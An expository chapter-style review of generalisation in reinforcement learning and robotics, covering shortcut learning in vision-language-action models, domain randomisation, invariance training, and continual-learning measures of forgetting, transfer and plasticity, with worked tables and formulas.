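A shortcut can also make an agent look robust. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions harmed the performance of most vision-language-action models less than moving the camera or the robot arm did. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for OpenVLA-OFT's small drop in performance: it understands language well, it picks out a few keywords, or it makes little use of the instructions. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because some rewordings removed the keywords, for example by replacing "plate" with "flat surface used for holding food".

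The tests with blank instructions supported the third explanation: success hardly changed on the Object tasks, in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. The scene alone was enough to determine which item it picked up. If a policy's choice of action a depends only on the picture o and not on the instruction ℓ, then

π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | o),

and no rewording of ℓ can change its success rate. The generalisation gap is zero because the policy does not use the factor.

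Swapping the goal shows what such a policy has learned. Fei and colleagues kept the scene and asked for a different item in it, such as butter instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly every case they examined, the robot put the original item in the basket. Like the CoinRun agent, it carried out the wrong task skilfully. The words and objects were ordinary for these tasks and only their combination was new, so it is hard to blame the failure on strange input.

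These tests do not justify the broader claim by Fei and colleagues that almost all the models ignore language. They ran the goal swap only on the Object tasks, where they had seen the strongest signs of the problem. Under rewording, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on the Object tasks but 53.2% on the Goal tasks. The Goal tasks share one scene and differ in what the robot must do there, so a model cannot identify the task from the image and should depend more on the instruction. This makes it puzzling that Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions markedly reduced performance only on the tasks with many steps.

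When Fei and colleagues blacked out both cameras instead of only the outside one, success fell almost to zero, so the models were not just replaying memorised movements regardless of what they saw. But a completely black picture is very different from anything in training, so this result doesn't show which visual information the models normally use.

### Could any unfamiliar input cause the same failure?

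Neural networks can fail on an unfamiliar input without having learned a shortcut. For example, Beukman and colleagues' CartPole agents failed when irrelevant inputs changed, even though those inputs had stayed constant in training and so could not have served as cues. New backgrounds in KAGE-Bench may hurt performance in a similar way. Likewise, removing the opponent from the Pong image might disrupt a network that had been tracking the ball.

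This objection applies only to tests that the agent fails. A robot that succeeds with a blank instruction did not need the instruction, however strange a blank one is. The objection is also weaker when a test recombines familiar parts, as the frozen paddle and the swapped groceries do, although the new combination is still unfamiliar. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is never far from the ball when the ball is in play at the opponent's end, so training does not determine what the network does when they are far apart there.

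A matched control can measure the effect of unfamiliarity. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recolours the bricks in Breakout and, separately, the score display and the wall above, which changes about the same number of pixels. If only one of these changes harms an agent, the number of unfamiliar pixels cannot be the reason. Similarly, in the HackAtari results, the PPO agent scored 391 in the original Breakout, 413 when all the bricks were red, and 4 when the much smaller paddle and ball were red. Red bricks alone did harm another algorithm, i-DQN, cutting its score from 259 to 103.

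The kind of mistake can also help show whether the agent learned a shortcut. Confusion alone would be unlikely to send an agent through a permeable wall 114 times out of 114, or to make a robot arm neatly deliver the soup when the instruction asks for butter. Pong scores lack this detail, because a missed ball lowers the score by one point wherever the paddle was. An experimenter could freeze the opponent at many different heights, record where the agent puts its paddle, and estimate the weight w from the earlier formula. The estimate would be near 1 if the agent follows the opponent and near 0 if it follows the ball. If the unfamiliar combination had merely disrupted the network, neither the opponent's height nor the ball's would predict the paddle's position well.

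## Does training on varied conditions prepare an agent for new ones?

If one unfamiliar colour can break an agent, an obvious remedy is to show it many colours in training. Domain randomisation extends this idea to every factor that a simulator can set. The experimenter chooses the factors and a range for each, draws new values for every training episode, and then tests the agent inside and outside the ranges. For the wheeled robot, the procedure might be:

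```
ranges = {floor colour: any, light: 0.3 to 0.9, friction: 0.4 to 1.0}

for each training episode:
    c = one random value from each range
    run the policy in the simulator with setting c
    update the policy from the rewards it earned

test the policy in the baseline setting
for each factor, with the others at baseline:
    test on new values inside its range
    test on values outside its range
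```

Training then favours the policy with the highest average return over all the ranges. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why averaging can teach a network to ignore a factor. Let x be what matters for the task, such as an object's position, and e what doesn't, such as its texture. They produce a picture o(x, e), for which the correct answer is y. Training minimises the average error

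L = E_e E_x [ error(o(x, e), y) ].

If the correct answer does not depend on a factor such as brightness, any influence of that factor on the network's answer only adds error. Suppose a network estimates position as x + k·(b − b₀), where x is the true position, b is the brightness and b₀ is its usual value. If the brightness is always b₀ in training, the error is zero for every k, so training does not push k towards zero. If the brightness varies evenly within a distance r of b₀, the mean squared error is k²r²/3, which is zero only when k = 0. A real network may learn to ignore brightness inside the training range but still respond to it outside.

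The argument fails for factors that change the right action. For example, an agent trained under different values of gravity learns a compromise between them unless it can infer the current value. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice in robotics, which is to calibrate the simulator against the real robot, randomise around the calibrated values, and train a policy with memory.

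### From coloured blocks to a Rubik's cube

The method became well known through a system that located objects but did not choose actions. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on simulated pictures of a table and tested it on real ones. They hypothesised that, with enough variety in the simulator, the network would treat real images as just another variation. They randomised the textures, the lights, the number and shape of other objects, and the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres. They deliberately made the textures unrealistic, using plain colours, gradients and checker patterns.

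On 480 webcam pictures of eight simple shapes, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects among clutter. The network still did better on new simulated pictures, where the error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres. Tobin and colleagues also tested changes to the training. The number of textures, the presence of other objects and the movement of the camera all affected accuracy on real pictures, but adding random noise to the images did not.

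Someone has to choose how widely to vary each condition, and too wide a range can prevent an agent from learning anything. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that widens the ranges automatically during training. Such an algorithm might start with friction fixed at 0.8, test the agent at the edges of the current range, and move an edge outwards once the agent does well enough there. The agent then meets difficult settings only after it has learned to handle easier ones.

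Akkaya and colleagues trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while ordinary software computed which turns would solve it. The hand's policy had a memory, and they found signs that it adapted to each new environment as it acted. The simulator's accuracy still mattered, even with randomised training conditions. When they ran the same commands on the real and simulated hands, the joints moved differently, and correcting the simulator improved performance significantly.

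### More training scenes, smaller gaps

Factor World directly measures how much training variety helps. Xie and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, each with its own values of all the factors, and then changed one factor at a time. The largest generalisation gap for any factor was about 40 percentage points with 5 environments and below 10 with 100.

The total number of demonstrations stayed the same as the number of environments increased. In the task of moving a block to a goal, 2,000 demonstrations were split into 400 per environment for 5 environments, or 20 per environment for 100. The improvement therefore came from spreading the same amount of data over more scenes. Success in the changed environments rose, so the gap did not shrink only because training scores fell, though they did fall slightly for some policies.

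These tests mostly stayed close to the training conditions. The textures and extra objects were new, but the brightness, camera positions and table positions came from the same ranges as in training. A gap below 10 points shows that 100 examples covered those ranges well, but the tests didn't measure how the policy would perform with a camera positioned outside them.

Xie and colleagues found that adding demonstrations from other places and tasks raised the real robot's success under every change they tried. However, the full dataset was nearly three times as large as the part recorded in the test setting, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

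### Training on the factors in the test

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes that varied most of the factors in LIBERO-Plus. The table compares the model's scores before and after retraining, and the last column shows how many of the original failures the retraining removed.

| Factor | Varied in retraining | Success before | Success after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
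| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
| Light | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| Layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Instructions | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Starting pose | No | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |
| All variants | | 67.9% | 79.5% | 36% |

Camera changes make up about a sixth of the benchmark but account for half of the rise in the total score. Starting pose, the only factor the retraining left out entirely, had the smallest proportional drop in failures. It still improved by 8.6 points, which suggests that some of the other gains also came from extra training in general. The comparison does not include a model trained for equally long on unaltered scenes, which would have separated the effect of varied conditions from that of extra training.

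Fei and colleagues made their recordings by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded, which limited the factors they could vary. This method works well when only the scene's appearance changes. From a different starting pose, however, the same movements would take the gripper to the wrong place, so the new recordings would need new actions.

Retraining also changed what the camera test measures. The original model had not been trained with moved cameras, so its 55.6% measures how well it coped with a kind of change absent from its training. The retrained model had trained on nearby camera positions, so its 92.8% measures how well it handles new values of a familiar factor. A factory that expects its cameras to shift would benefit from training for that, and the second score is the relevant one. Judging how a model will cope with changes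 nobody has listed requires testing a factor absent from its training, and the camera test no longer does this for the retrained model.

One solution is to withhold a whole factor from training and test on it. LIBERO-Plus happened to do this with starting pose, and the low score on that factor suggests that training on altered images did little to prepare the arm for unfamiliar starting positions. A fuller study would train several policies, each with a different factor withheld, which would require one training run per factor.

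### What agents learned from random colours

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, did withhold whole factors. They trained two simulated robot arms, called Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball that they could see only through a camera. For half of the agents, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every time step. The lighting, the camera and the physics stayed the same, and no second object ever appeared. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. These are the success rates of agents with joint readings, averaged over five training runs:

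| Test | Fetch, ordinary training | Fetch, random colours | Jaco, ordinary training | Jaco, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Blue ball added | 99.5% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 99.1% |
| Yellow ball added | 87.5% | 99.5% | 45.1% | 98.7% |
| Red cube added | 24.3% | 96.3% | 25.8% | 97.0% |
| Dim light | 32.5% | 98.3% | 58.7% | 44.2% |
| Reflective table or floor | 57.0% | 98.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
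| Camera moved 20 cm | 0% | 15.3% | 39.9% | 35.6% |
| Robot invisible | 0% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 91.6% |

The ordinary Jaco agents did much worse with a yellow ball than with a blue one. They seem to have looked for any large patch of red, and yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light. Training with random colours probably prevented this shortcut because it sometimes made the floor or the arm red, so redness alone no longer identified the ball.

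Training on random colours may protect against the red cube less than the table suggests. Dai and colleagues also tested the best agent of each kind with the cube in nine different places. They conclude that position has little effect, because the scores varied little. But the agents trained on random colours averaged 49% for Fetch and 46% for Jaco, about half their scores in the main test. The ordinary agents scored 35% and 20%, so randomisation still helped, but only partly.

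Training on random colours helped little or not at all when the camera moved. In dim light, it raised the Fetch arm's success by 66 points but lowered the Jaco arm's by 14. Varying one visual factor in training can therefore help an agent cope with changes in another, but not reliably.

When the arm was invisible, only the Jaco agents trained with both random colours and joint readings still reached the ball. They had learned to work out where the arm was from the readings. Agents trained with joint readings but without random colours failed, either because they relied on the picture or because the missing arm made it too different from the pictures they had trained on. Randomisation led agents to use the readings, perhaps because these were more consistent than the arm's constantly changing colours.

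The procedure should include a test in the baseline setting, because training may not prepare an agent for every setting within the chosen ranges. Jaco agents trained with random colours and without joint readings succeeded almost every time with random colours, but only 65% of the time with the simulator's plain look, which lies within the range of random ones. The gap remained when the colours were kept fixed during each training episode, so colour changes within an episode did not cause it.

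### When training without noise works better

Dai and colleagues' agents did badly in a simpler world than the one they trained in. By contrast, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that agents trained in a calm world sometimes did better in a noisy one than agents trained in the noisy one. The name comes from tennis, where a player may learn the strokes better indoors, without wind.

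Bono and colleagues built small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and listed every possible state. They added random numbers to the probabilities of moving from each state to the others, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Choosing "right" always moves Pac-Man one square to the right in the ordinary game, but in the noisy game it can occasionally lead to a state the rules would not normally allow. The researchers drew new noise before each game, so the agents trained with it experienced a form of domain randomisation.

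One study compared agents trained with and without noise by testing both in noisy games. Across 60 game variants, it trained each kind of agent for 1,000 episodes, and each average score covered 500 agents. The agents trained without noise did better in many variants of all three games, though not all variants. Some variants changed the opponents' behaviour instead of adding noise. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. With so many agents in each average, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so a low p-value does not mean that the advantage was large.

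Training without noise can produce a better agent for the noisy game only if training with noise fails to find the best policy in the time available, since no other policy can do better on that game. Noise makes an action's value harder to estimate because the same action can lead to different places. Training without noise may therefore produce a good policy sooner.

Bono and colleagues offer an explanation based on exploration. They compared agents trained with and without noise, and counted the state-action pairs that only one of the two had tried during training. When the share of such pairs was small, agents trained without noise tended to do as well or better. When it was large, agents trained with noise tended to do better, presumably because the others had never practised in situations that the noise created. This helps predict when training without noise won't hurt performance, but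 it doesn't explain why such training can be better.

The supporting correlations are modest, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The paper defines the reward gap as the score of the agents trained without noise minus that of the others, so the explanation implies negative correlations, but these are positive. One of the definitions may be reversed.

Most of these agents stored a separate value for every state and action in a table, which is possible only in very small games, but 50 agents that used neural networks gave consistent results in Pac-Man. The effect also fits the results from CausalWorld, where agents that faced random values of every factor from the start learned no useful skill. Akkaya and colleagues instead started with narrow ranges and widened them, which keeps early learning easy and adds variety later.

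### Training for invariance directly

With domain randomisation, the network has to learn for itself which factors don't matter. Other methods aim to make the network's internal description of a picture *invariant*, or unaffected by those factors.

Image augmentation is the technique most similar to randomisation. Randomisation changes the simulator's settings, while augmentation changes the resulting image (*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, 2020). On Xie and colleagues' real robot, random crops helped most with new camera positions and new table textures. The texture result surprised them, since cropping does not alter a texture. Cropping can also hurt learning, as it did in KAGE-Bench, where several methods based on it never learned the game.

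A second approach is to store each property separately. The agent in *DARLA* (2017) first learns to describe unlabelled pictures by basic properties such as position and colour. It then learns to act on that description, and is tested in new conditions without further training. If colour has its own place in the description, a policy can more easily use position and ignore colour, although it may not do so. The researchers report a median improvement of 270.3% over other agents in the new conditions. Percentages like this can be large when the other agents score close to zero, so the figure is little evidence of how well the agent performed.

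Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to aim for invariance. Let φ(o) be the network's description of a picture o, and f(o) the same picture after a visual change. Under certain smoothness assumptions, they derive an upper limit on the generalisation gap and conclude that the most important influence on it is the distance

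‖φ(f(o)) − φ(o)‖.

If this distance is zero for every picture, the policy receives the same representation before and after the change, so it behaves the same way. But a network could also reach zero by representing all pictures identically, which would leave the agent unable to tell them apart. The network has to ignore the change while still distinguishing states that call for different actions.

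Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, train for both requirements at once. Let z and z′ be the network's descriptions of two pictures. If the pictures show the same state from different angles, in different light or with different clutter, the penalty is ‖z − z′‖², which pulls the descriptions together. If they show different states, the penalty is

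max(0, 0.5 − ‖z − z′‖²),

which pushes the descriptions apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5. The network also learns to predict how the camera moved between two pictures and where the important objects are. At the same time, the policy learns from ordinary demonstrations.

The pictures for these extra tasks can show motionless scenes, so they need neither recorded actions nor realistic physics, which makes varied pictures much easier to produce. On real robot arms, the method raised average success under new viewpoints, lighting and clutter by about 40% over plain imitation learning, and by 18% over training on pictures altered by generative models. (Judging by the researchers' other figures, these are percentage points.) They tested each method 20 times, so the larger difference is more convincing. Without the two prediction tasks, success was about 29 points lower.

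More variety in training continued to help. With ten altered views per scene, the success rate from new camera positions rose from 27% with 100 scenes to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the number of altered views per scene from 5 to 20 raised it from 38% to 48%. Yang and colleagues trained and tested the network on changes in viewpoint, lighting and clutter, so the results show how well it handles new values of familiar factors. They did not focus on other kinds of change, such as new objects.

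## What happens when factors change while the agent keeps learning?

With domain randomisation, factors take new values in every episode, so the agent keeps practising on the whole range. A working robot may instead spend months on a dry floor and then months on a wet one. If it keeps learning, it can adapt to the wet floor, but the updates that help it there may ruin its driving on the dry one.

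In *continual reinforcement learning*, agents keep learning as conditions or goals change. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe two opposite ways these agents can fail. In *catastrophic forgetting*, new learning damages abilities the agent already had. In *loss of plasticity*, earlier learning gradually reduces the agent's ability to learn anything new. In most experiments, the agent trains on a sequence of tasks for a fixed time each, and researchers test it on all of them during training.

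### Measuring forgetting and transfer

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) gives three standard measures. If an agent trains on N tasks for Δ steps each, training ends at time T = N·Δ. The agent's success rate on task i at time t is p_i(t).

- *Average performance* is the mean success rate over all tasks at the end: P(T) = (1/N) · Σ p_i(T).
- *Forgetting* is the success rate on a task just after training on it, minus the rate at the end: F_i = p_i(i·Δ) − p_i(T).
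- *Forward transfer* is the head start that earlier tasks give: FT_i = (A_i − B_i)/(1 − B_i). Here A_i is the average success rate on task i while the agent trains on it, and B_i is the same average for a new agent that trains on task i alone.

The wheeled robot might train on floors with friction 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 in turn. These success rates are invented:

| Floor friction | After the first floor | After the second | After the third | Average while training on this floor | Same average for a new agent |
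|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 90% | 52% | 60% |

Average performance at the end is (50 + 70 + 90)/3 = 70%. Forgetting is 40 points on the first floor, 10 on the second and 0 on the third, an average of about 17. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the last task, which the agent has had no time to forget, so its formula would give an average of 25 points. Forward transfer is 0 for the first floor, (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30 for the second and (0.52 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = −0.20 for the third. The average is only 0.03 because earlier training helped on the second floor but hindered on the third.

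Like the generalisation gap, forgetting can be low because an agent performs badly on every task. In *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a sequence of tasks based on the Atari game Freeway. MaskNet had forgetting of only 0.04, but its average performance was 0.06. Their own method, CKA-RL, had forgetting of 0.45 and an average performance of 0.79.

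CKA-RL can probably forget so much and still average 0.79 because it saves a separate set of weights for each task and is tested with the right set each time. Tested this way, it averaged 0.75 over three task sequences. When Hu and colleagues tested only the final policy on all the tasks, it scored 0.40.

### Why change one factor instead of the whole game?

Early studies of forgetting often trained an agent on a sequence of different Atari games. If the agent plays the fifth game badly, it may have lost some of its ability to learn, or the fifth game may be hard. Wołczyk and colleagues add that the games have too little in common for skills to transfer, and that a sequence of ten typically takes 100 million steps or more.

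Changing only one factor across a sequence of tasks avoids much of this ambiguity. Suppose the wheeled robot trains on a red floor, then a blue one, then a green one. The best action in each latent state stays the same, and so does the best possible return. If the robot then does worse on the red floor, training on the other floors must have caused the drop. The experimenter can also vary the size of the change, for example by shifting the hue by 10 degrees in one sequence and 120 degrees in another, to test whether it affects forgetting. HackAtari's variations of a single game can serve as task sequences in the same way.

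Physical factors and goals need an extra check, because one value may make the task harder than another. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to park a car at four angles in turn. PPO and Drama (an agent that learns a model of its environment) forgot earlier angles after the task changed. Soft actor-critic, which stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and keeps learning from it, remembered the earlier tasks as long as the buffer still held enough samples of them.

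The order of the parking tasks also mattered. Agents that began with parallel parking later did worse at diagonal and perpendicular parking than agents that began with perpendicular parking. The researchers suggest that trying to learn parallel parking first left a bias that made the later tasks harder to learn. Training a new agent on each task alone, and also running the sequence in more than one order, would therefore help separate interference between tasks from the difficulty of each task.

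A robot's load and the floor under it change, and Wołczyk and colleagues name wear to a robot's hardware as a reason to study continual learning. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, object that sequences with varying physics can be unrealistic, because real physics does not change. That is a fair point about gravity, but not about these other factors.

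### A door and a drawer with the same coordinates

Continual World, the benchmark of Wołczyk and colleagues, gives one simulated robot arm ten tasks with everyday objects, such as hammering, closing a tap and pushing a block, instead of a series of unrelated games. The full sequence repeats the ten tasks twice, with a million steps on each. Many of the methods they tested prevented forgetting fairly well, but this reduced their forward transfer. A good method should reach a forward transfer of at least 0.46 on this sequence, the score an agent would get by starting each task from the most helpful earlier one. The methods struggled to beat simple baselines.

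Liu and colleagues argue that some tasks of this kind conflict physically. The agent receives 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the objects. The numbers for the first object give the position of the door handle when the task is to open a door, and of the drawer handle when the task is to open a drawer. A drawer handle moves in a straight line when the gripper pulls it out by 25 centimetres. The handle of a door half a metre wide moves on an arc, so when it is 25 centimetres out, it has also moved almost 7 centimetres to one side. The same observation and action therefore lead to different next states, and no single model of the world can predict both.

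In the terminology of contextual environments, the dynamics depend on a factor c that the agent cannot see. An agent can handle this if it has a separate output for each task and a label indicating which one to use. Wołczyk and colleagues used this setup and acknowledge that the agent could not infer the task from its observations. Without the label, poor performance could result from contradictory tasks rather than forgetting.

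Liu and colleagues' alternative, Continual Bench, puts six tasks in a circle around one robot: unplugging a peg, closing a tap, moving an object, opening a door, closing a window and pressing a button. The door and the window are always there, each in its own place, so the dynamics stay the same and only the reward and the starting state change. Consecutive tasks are far apart in the circle, so the agent gets little practice at the old one while it learns the new one.

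The table shows average success over all six tasks at the end of training, from seven runs of each agent. The agents with a world model learn to predict what their actions will do, then plan with those predictions.

| Agent | Learning only from the current task | Learning from all past data |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 0.7% | 41.5% |
| World model, ordinary network | 24.9% | 73.1% |

Forgetting explains only part of soft actor-critic's low scores. Even the version with all past data averaged a success rate of about 22% on the task it was currently learning.

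Liu and colleagues also designed a world model that does not need to store past data. It turns each state and action into a long list of features φ by a fixed rule, and predicts the change in state, y, as a weighted sum of them. The best weights are

W = (Σ φφᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ · Σ φyᵀ,

where the sums run over everything the agent has experienced, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The agent has to keep only the two sums and add a term to each at every step. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, data from the last task count no more than data from the first. This agent reached 72.9%, almost the same as the ordinary network with all past data. Like the other planning agents, it receives the reward rule for each new task and does not have to learn it.

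### 150 objects, one new one at a time

*CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) uses much longer sequences of simpler tasks. In one of them, a simulated two-wheeled robot starts 45 centimetres from an object and sees it through a 20-by-20-pixel camera. It can turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop. It earns small rewards for facing the object as it approaches. Touching the object ends the episode, and the robot gains 10 points if the object is pushable or loses 10 if it is not. The robot must therefore drive into pushable objects and stop in front of the others.

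There are 150 objects, one for each combination of five colours, five shapes (such as a cube or a pyramid) and six symbols on their faces. Each task has four objects, and the next task replaces one of them, so the fifth task is the first with none of the original four. The agent uses DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, and its replay buffer holds roughly five tasks' worth of experience.

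In a second sequence, the robot follows the middle of three coloured lines. It must also light one of six lamps in the first half of the track and possibly a different one in the second half. The colours of the three lines determine which lamps it should light, and there are again 150 combinations.

The table shows how well the agent still performed the first task after training on later ones. Scores are returns per episode for pushing and average rewards per time step for line following. In the simplified versions, the network receives the colours, shapes and symbols directly instead of an image, and a fixed program steers.

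| After training on task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, camera images | 11.8 | 11.9 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.1 | 4.0 |
| Pushing, simplified | 13.8 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Line following, camera images | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Line following, simplified | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 0.33 | −0.75 | −0.32 |

The agents forgot the first task almost completely in every version, including the simplified ones, so poor vision can't be the main cause. With only three runs per version, the rise from −1.1 to 4.0 at the end of the first row may be due to chance.

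In line following, the agent has to use colour. Denker and Gepperth picked the correct lamps for each combination at random, so the agent has to memorise them. Random recolouring in training protected other agents against new floors, but here it would remove information the agent needs.

It is less clear what the robot has to notice about the objects it pushes. Denker and Gepperth write that shape, colour and symbol decide whether an object is pushable. But in their appendix each object has the number

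t = 30·shape + 6·colour + symbol,

and the reward depends on whether t is even or odd. Since 30 and 6 are both even, only the symbol makes a difference, and an ideal robot would ignore shape and colour. If the experiments followed this rule, the forgetting is surprising. The same six symbols keep coming back, so the agent went on practising the rule it needed for the first task. It had apparently learned that rule only for the shapes and colours it had met recently.

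These results cover only the first task, so they do not show whether the agent learned the 150th task as well as the first. A shorter sequence, in which a simulated arm moves its hand to ten target positions in turn, allows this check. New agents trained on a single position always learned to reach it. Denker and Gepperth conclude that catastrophic forgetting caused the poor results on the sequence.

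Their success rates, averaged over four runs, suggest that the main problem in this sequence was earlier tasks preventing new learning, rather than forgetting. On average, the agent reached a position 57.5% of the time just after training on it and 32.5% of the time at the end of the sequence. Forgetting therefore accounts for 25 points of the final shortfall, and the other 42.5 points were already present just after training on each position. For three of the ten positions, the success rate was zero immediately after training.

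### The same pole in rotated coordinates

If forgetting happens because an agent no longer practises old tasks, letting it practise them all should prevent it. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with tasks that differ only in how the agent observes them. The underlying task is CartPole, with its latent state s of four numbers. An observation wrapper multiplies s by a random *orthogonal* matrix, which rotates or mirrors the four numbers without losing information or changing the distances between states. In two dimensions, for instance, a quarter turn would change (a, b) into (−b, a). The wrapper then adds a label to identify the task:

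```
class RotatedState(ObservationWrapper):
    init(env, rotation, task):
        store env, rotation and task

    observation(s):
        label = [0, 0, 0]
        label[task] = 1
        return concatenate(rotation · s, label)

for seed in 0 … 49:
    tasks = []
    for i in 0 … 2:
        env = make("CartPole-v1")
        tasks.append(RotatedState(env, random_orthogonal(4), i))
    train on tasks[0], then on tasks[0–1], then on tasks[0–2]
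```

All three tasks have the same dynamics, rewards and best possible return. Pusch and colleagues confirmed that every algorithm could learn all three when trained on them together from the start, so one network can handle them all. An agent that trained on the tasks one after another, without returning to earlier ones, forgot the earlier ones.

In the main experiment, the agent kept learning from all the tasks it had met so far, drawing equal shares of experience from a separate replay buffer for each. At each change of task, the researchers emptied the buffers and collected 1,000 new steps of experience from every task, old and new, before learning resumed. They tested DQN and a discrete-action version of soft actor-critic on CartPole, and DDPG and the usual soft actor-critic on a similar task with continuous actions. They ran each algorithm with 50 seeds.

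With all four algorithms, performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one task change, then partly or fully recovered. This temporary loss is called the *stability gap*. It also occurred when the researchers kept the buffers and the internal state of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) instead of resetting them, so the resets had not caused it.

Most studies would miss such a drop because they test old tasks only when training on a new one ends. If the success rate on the first task goes from 95% to 40% and back to 95% during that training, the usual formula gives zero forgetting. Pusch and colleagues instead tested every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task. A robot that learned while it worked could do a lot of damage during such a drop, even if its skill later returned.

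They also looked at whether the drop was unavoidable. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the network's weights at the end of the first and second tasks. Points on the straight line between them are

θ(u) = (1 − u)·θ₁ + u·θ₂, with u from 0 to 1.

For both versions of soft actor-critic, networks along the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂ performed the first task about as well as the networks at its ends. The weights could have followed this line without losing the old skill, but training took them along a worse path. DQN and DDPG lost performance along the straight line too. The right data is therefore not enough to keep performance steady, and a remedy might have to change how the weights move just after a new task begins.

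### A walking robot on changing floors

The rotated tasks don't change the physics, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) did in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. A simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, had to move forward as fast and efficiently as possible. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. The values were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so friction was as likely to lie between 0.02 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 2. The ant had to adapt how it walked after each change.

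Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO did well until the first change in floor friction, then got worse with each new floor. Better variants of the algorithm lost some performance at each change but regained it. Ordinary PPO failed to relearn, which is a different problem from forgetting how it had walked on an earlier floor.

In a control experiment where Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Changing the friction was therefore not the only cause. Without this control, the first experiment would have seemed to show that changes in friction destroy the ability to learn. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it learns from even if the environment stays the same. Similar experiments usually stop after 3 million steps, so they may miss this collapse.

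In the networks that stopped learning, the weights had grown, many units were hardly ever active, and the remaining units duplicated one another. Adam, the usual optimiser, contributed to the problem because its standard settings let a sudden large error cause a very large change in the weights. Better settings reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

The most effective remedy was *continual backpropagation*, which resets a few of the least useful units to random values throughout training. At the rate used for the ant, it resets about one unit per layer every 40 updates. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it kept the ant learning through all the changes of friction. A strong penalty alone also preserved the ability to learn, but made it harder for the agent to find better ways to walk. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that continual backpropagation protects only the ability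 to learn, not old skills.

### New colours and new goals in Doom

The COOM benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues uses the first-person game Doom to compare visual changes with changes of goal. In the first sequence, the agent always has to find and shoot enemies on the same map. The eight tasks differ in such things as wall textures, the type and size of the enemies, and shadows. In the second sequence, the eight tasks also have different goals, some of which conflict. For example, one task rewards the agent for hunting enemies and another for hiding from them. An agent trains for 200,000 steps on each task, and a score of 1 matches soft actor-critic after full training on that task alone. These are some of the results, averaged over ten seeds:

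| Method | Mostly visual changes: average, forgetting, transfer | New goals: average, forgetting, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on each new task | 0.45, 0.75, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.23 |
| EWC | 0.76, −0.04, −0.55 | 0.65, 0.05, −0.38 |
| PackNet | 0.91, −0.01, 0.19 | 0.82, −0.01, 0.25 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.92, −0.03, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.00, 0.27 |

EWC discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, PackNet freezes them, and ClonEx-SAC keeps copying its old behaviour on stored samples. EWC hardly forgot anything, but it learned new tasks more slowly than an agent trained from scratch would (negative transfer).

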